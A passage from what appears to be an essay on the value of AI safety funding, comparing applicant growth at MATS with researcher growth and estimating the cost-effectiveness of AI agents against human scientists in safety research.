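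There are also more people who want to do AI safety research than places for them. According to *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, applications to MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers is growing only 1.25-fold. At those rates, there would be three times as many applicants per researcher in three years as there are now. Attracting one more student may then only change who gets a place. This competition reduces the counterfactual value of student groups and stipends, but has little effect on the value of a workshop that changes what established researchers study.

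The hardest change to represent is that AI systems now do some of the research. The CAIS models have no weight for an AI agent. In an experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, agents that tested ways to correct misbehaving models cost about $4 an hour before computing costs, or about $8,000 for 2,000 hours. The scientist in the CAIS comparison costs $500,000 for the same hours and has ten times the average ability. An agent working on the same topic would be as cost-effective as this scientist if its 2,000 hours were worth 0.16 of an average scientist's year (10 × 8,000 ÷ 500,000), which is slightly more than the models' weight for an engineer. Agents may well exceed that on problems with a quick automatic test, like those in the experiment. For other problems, there is not yet enough evidence to choose a weight.
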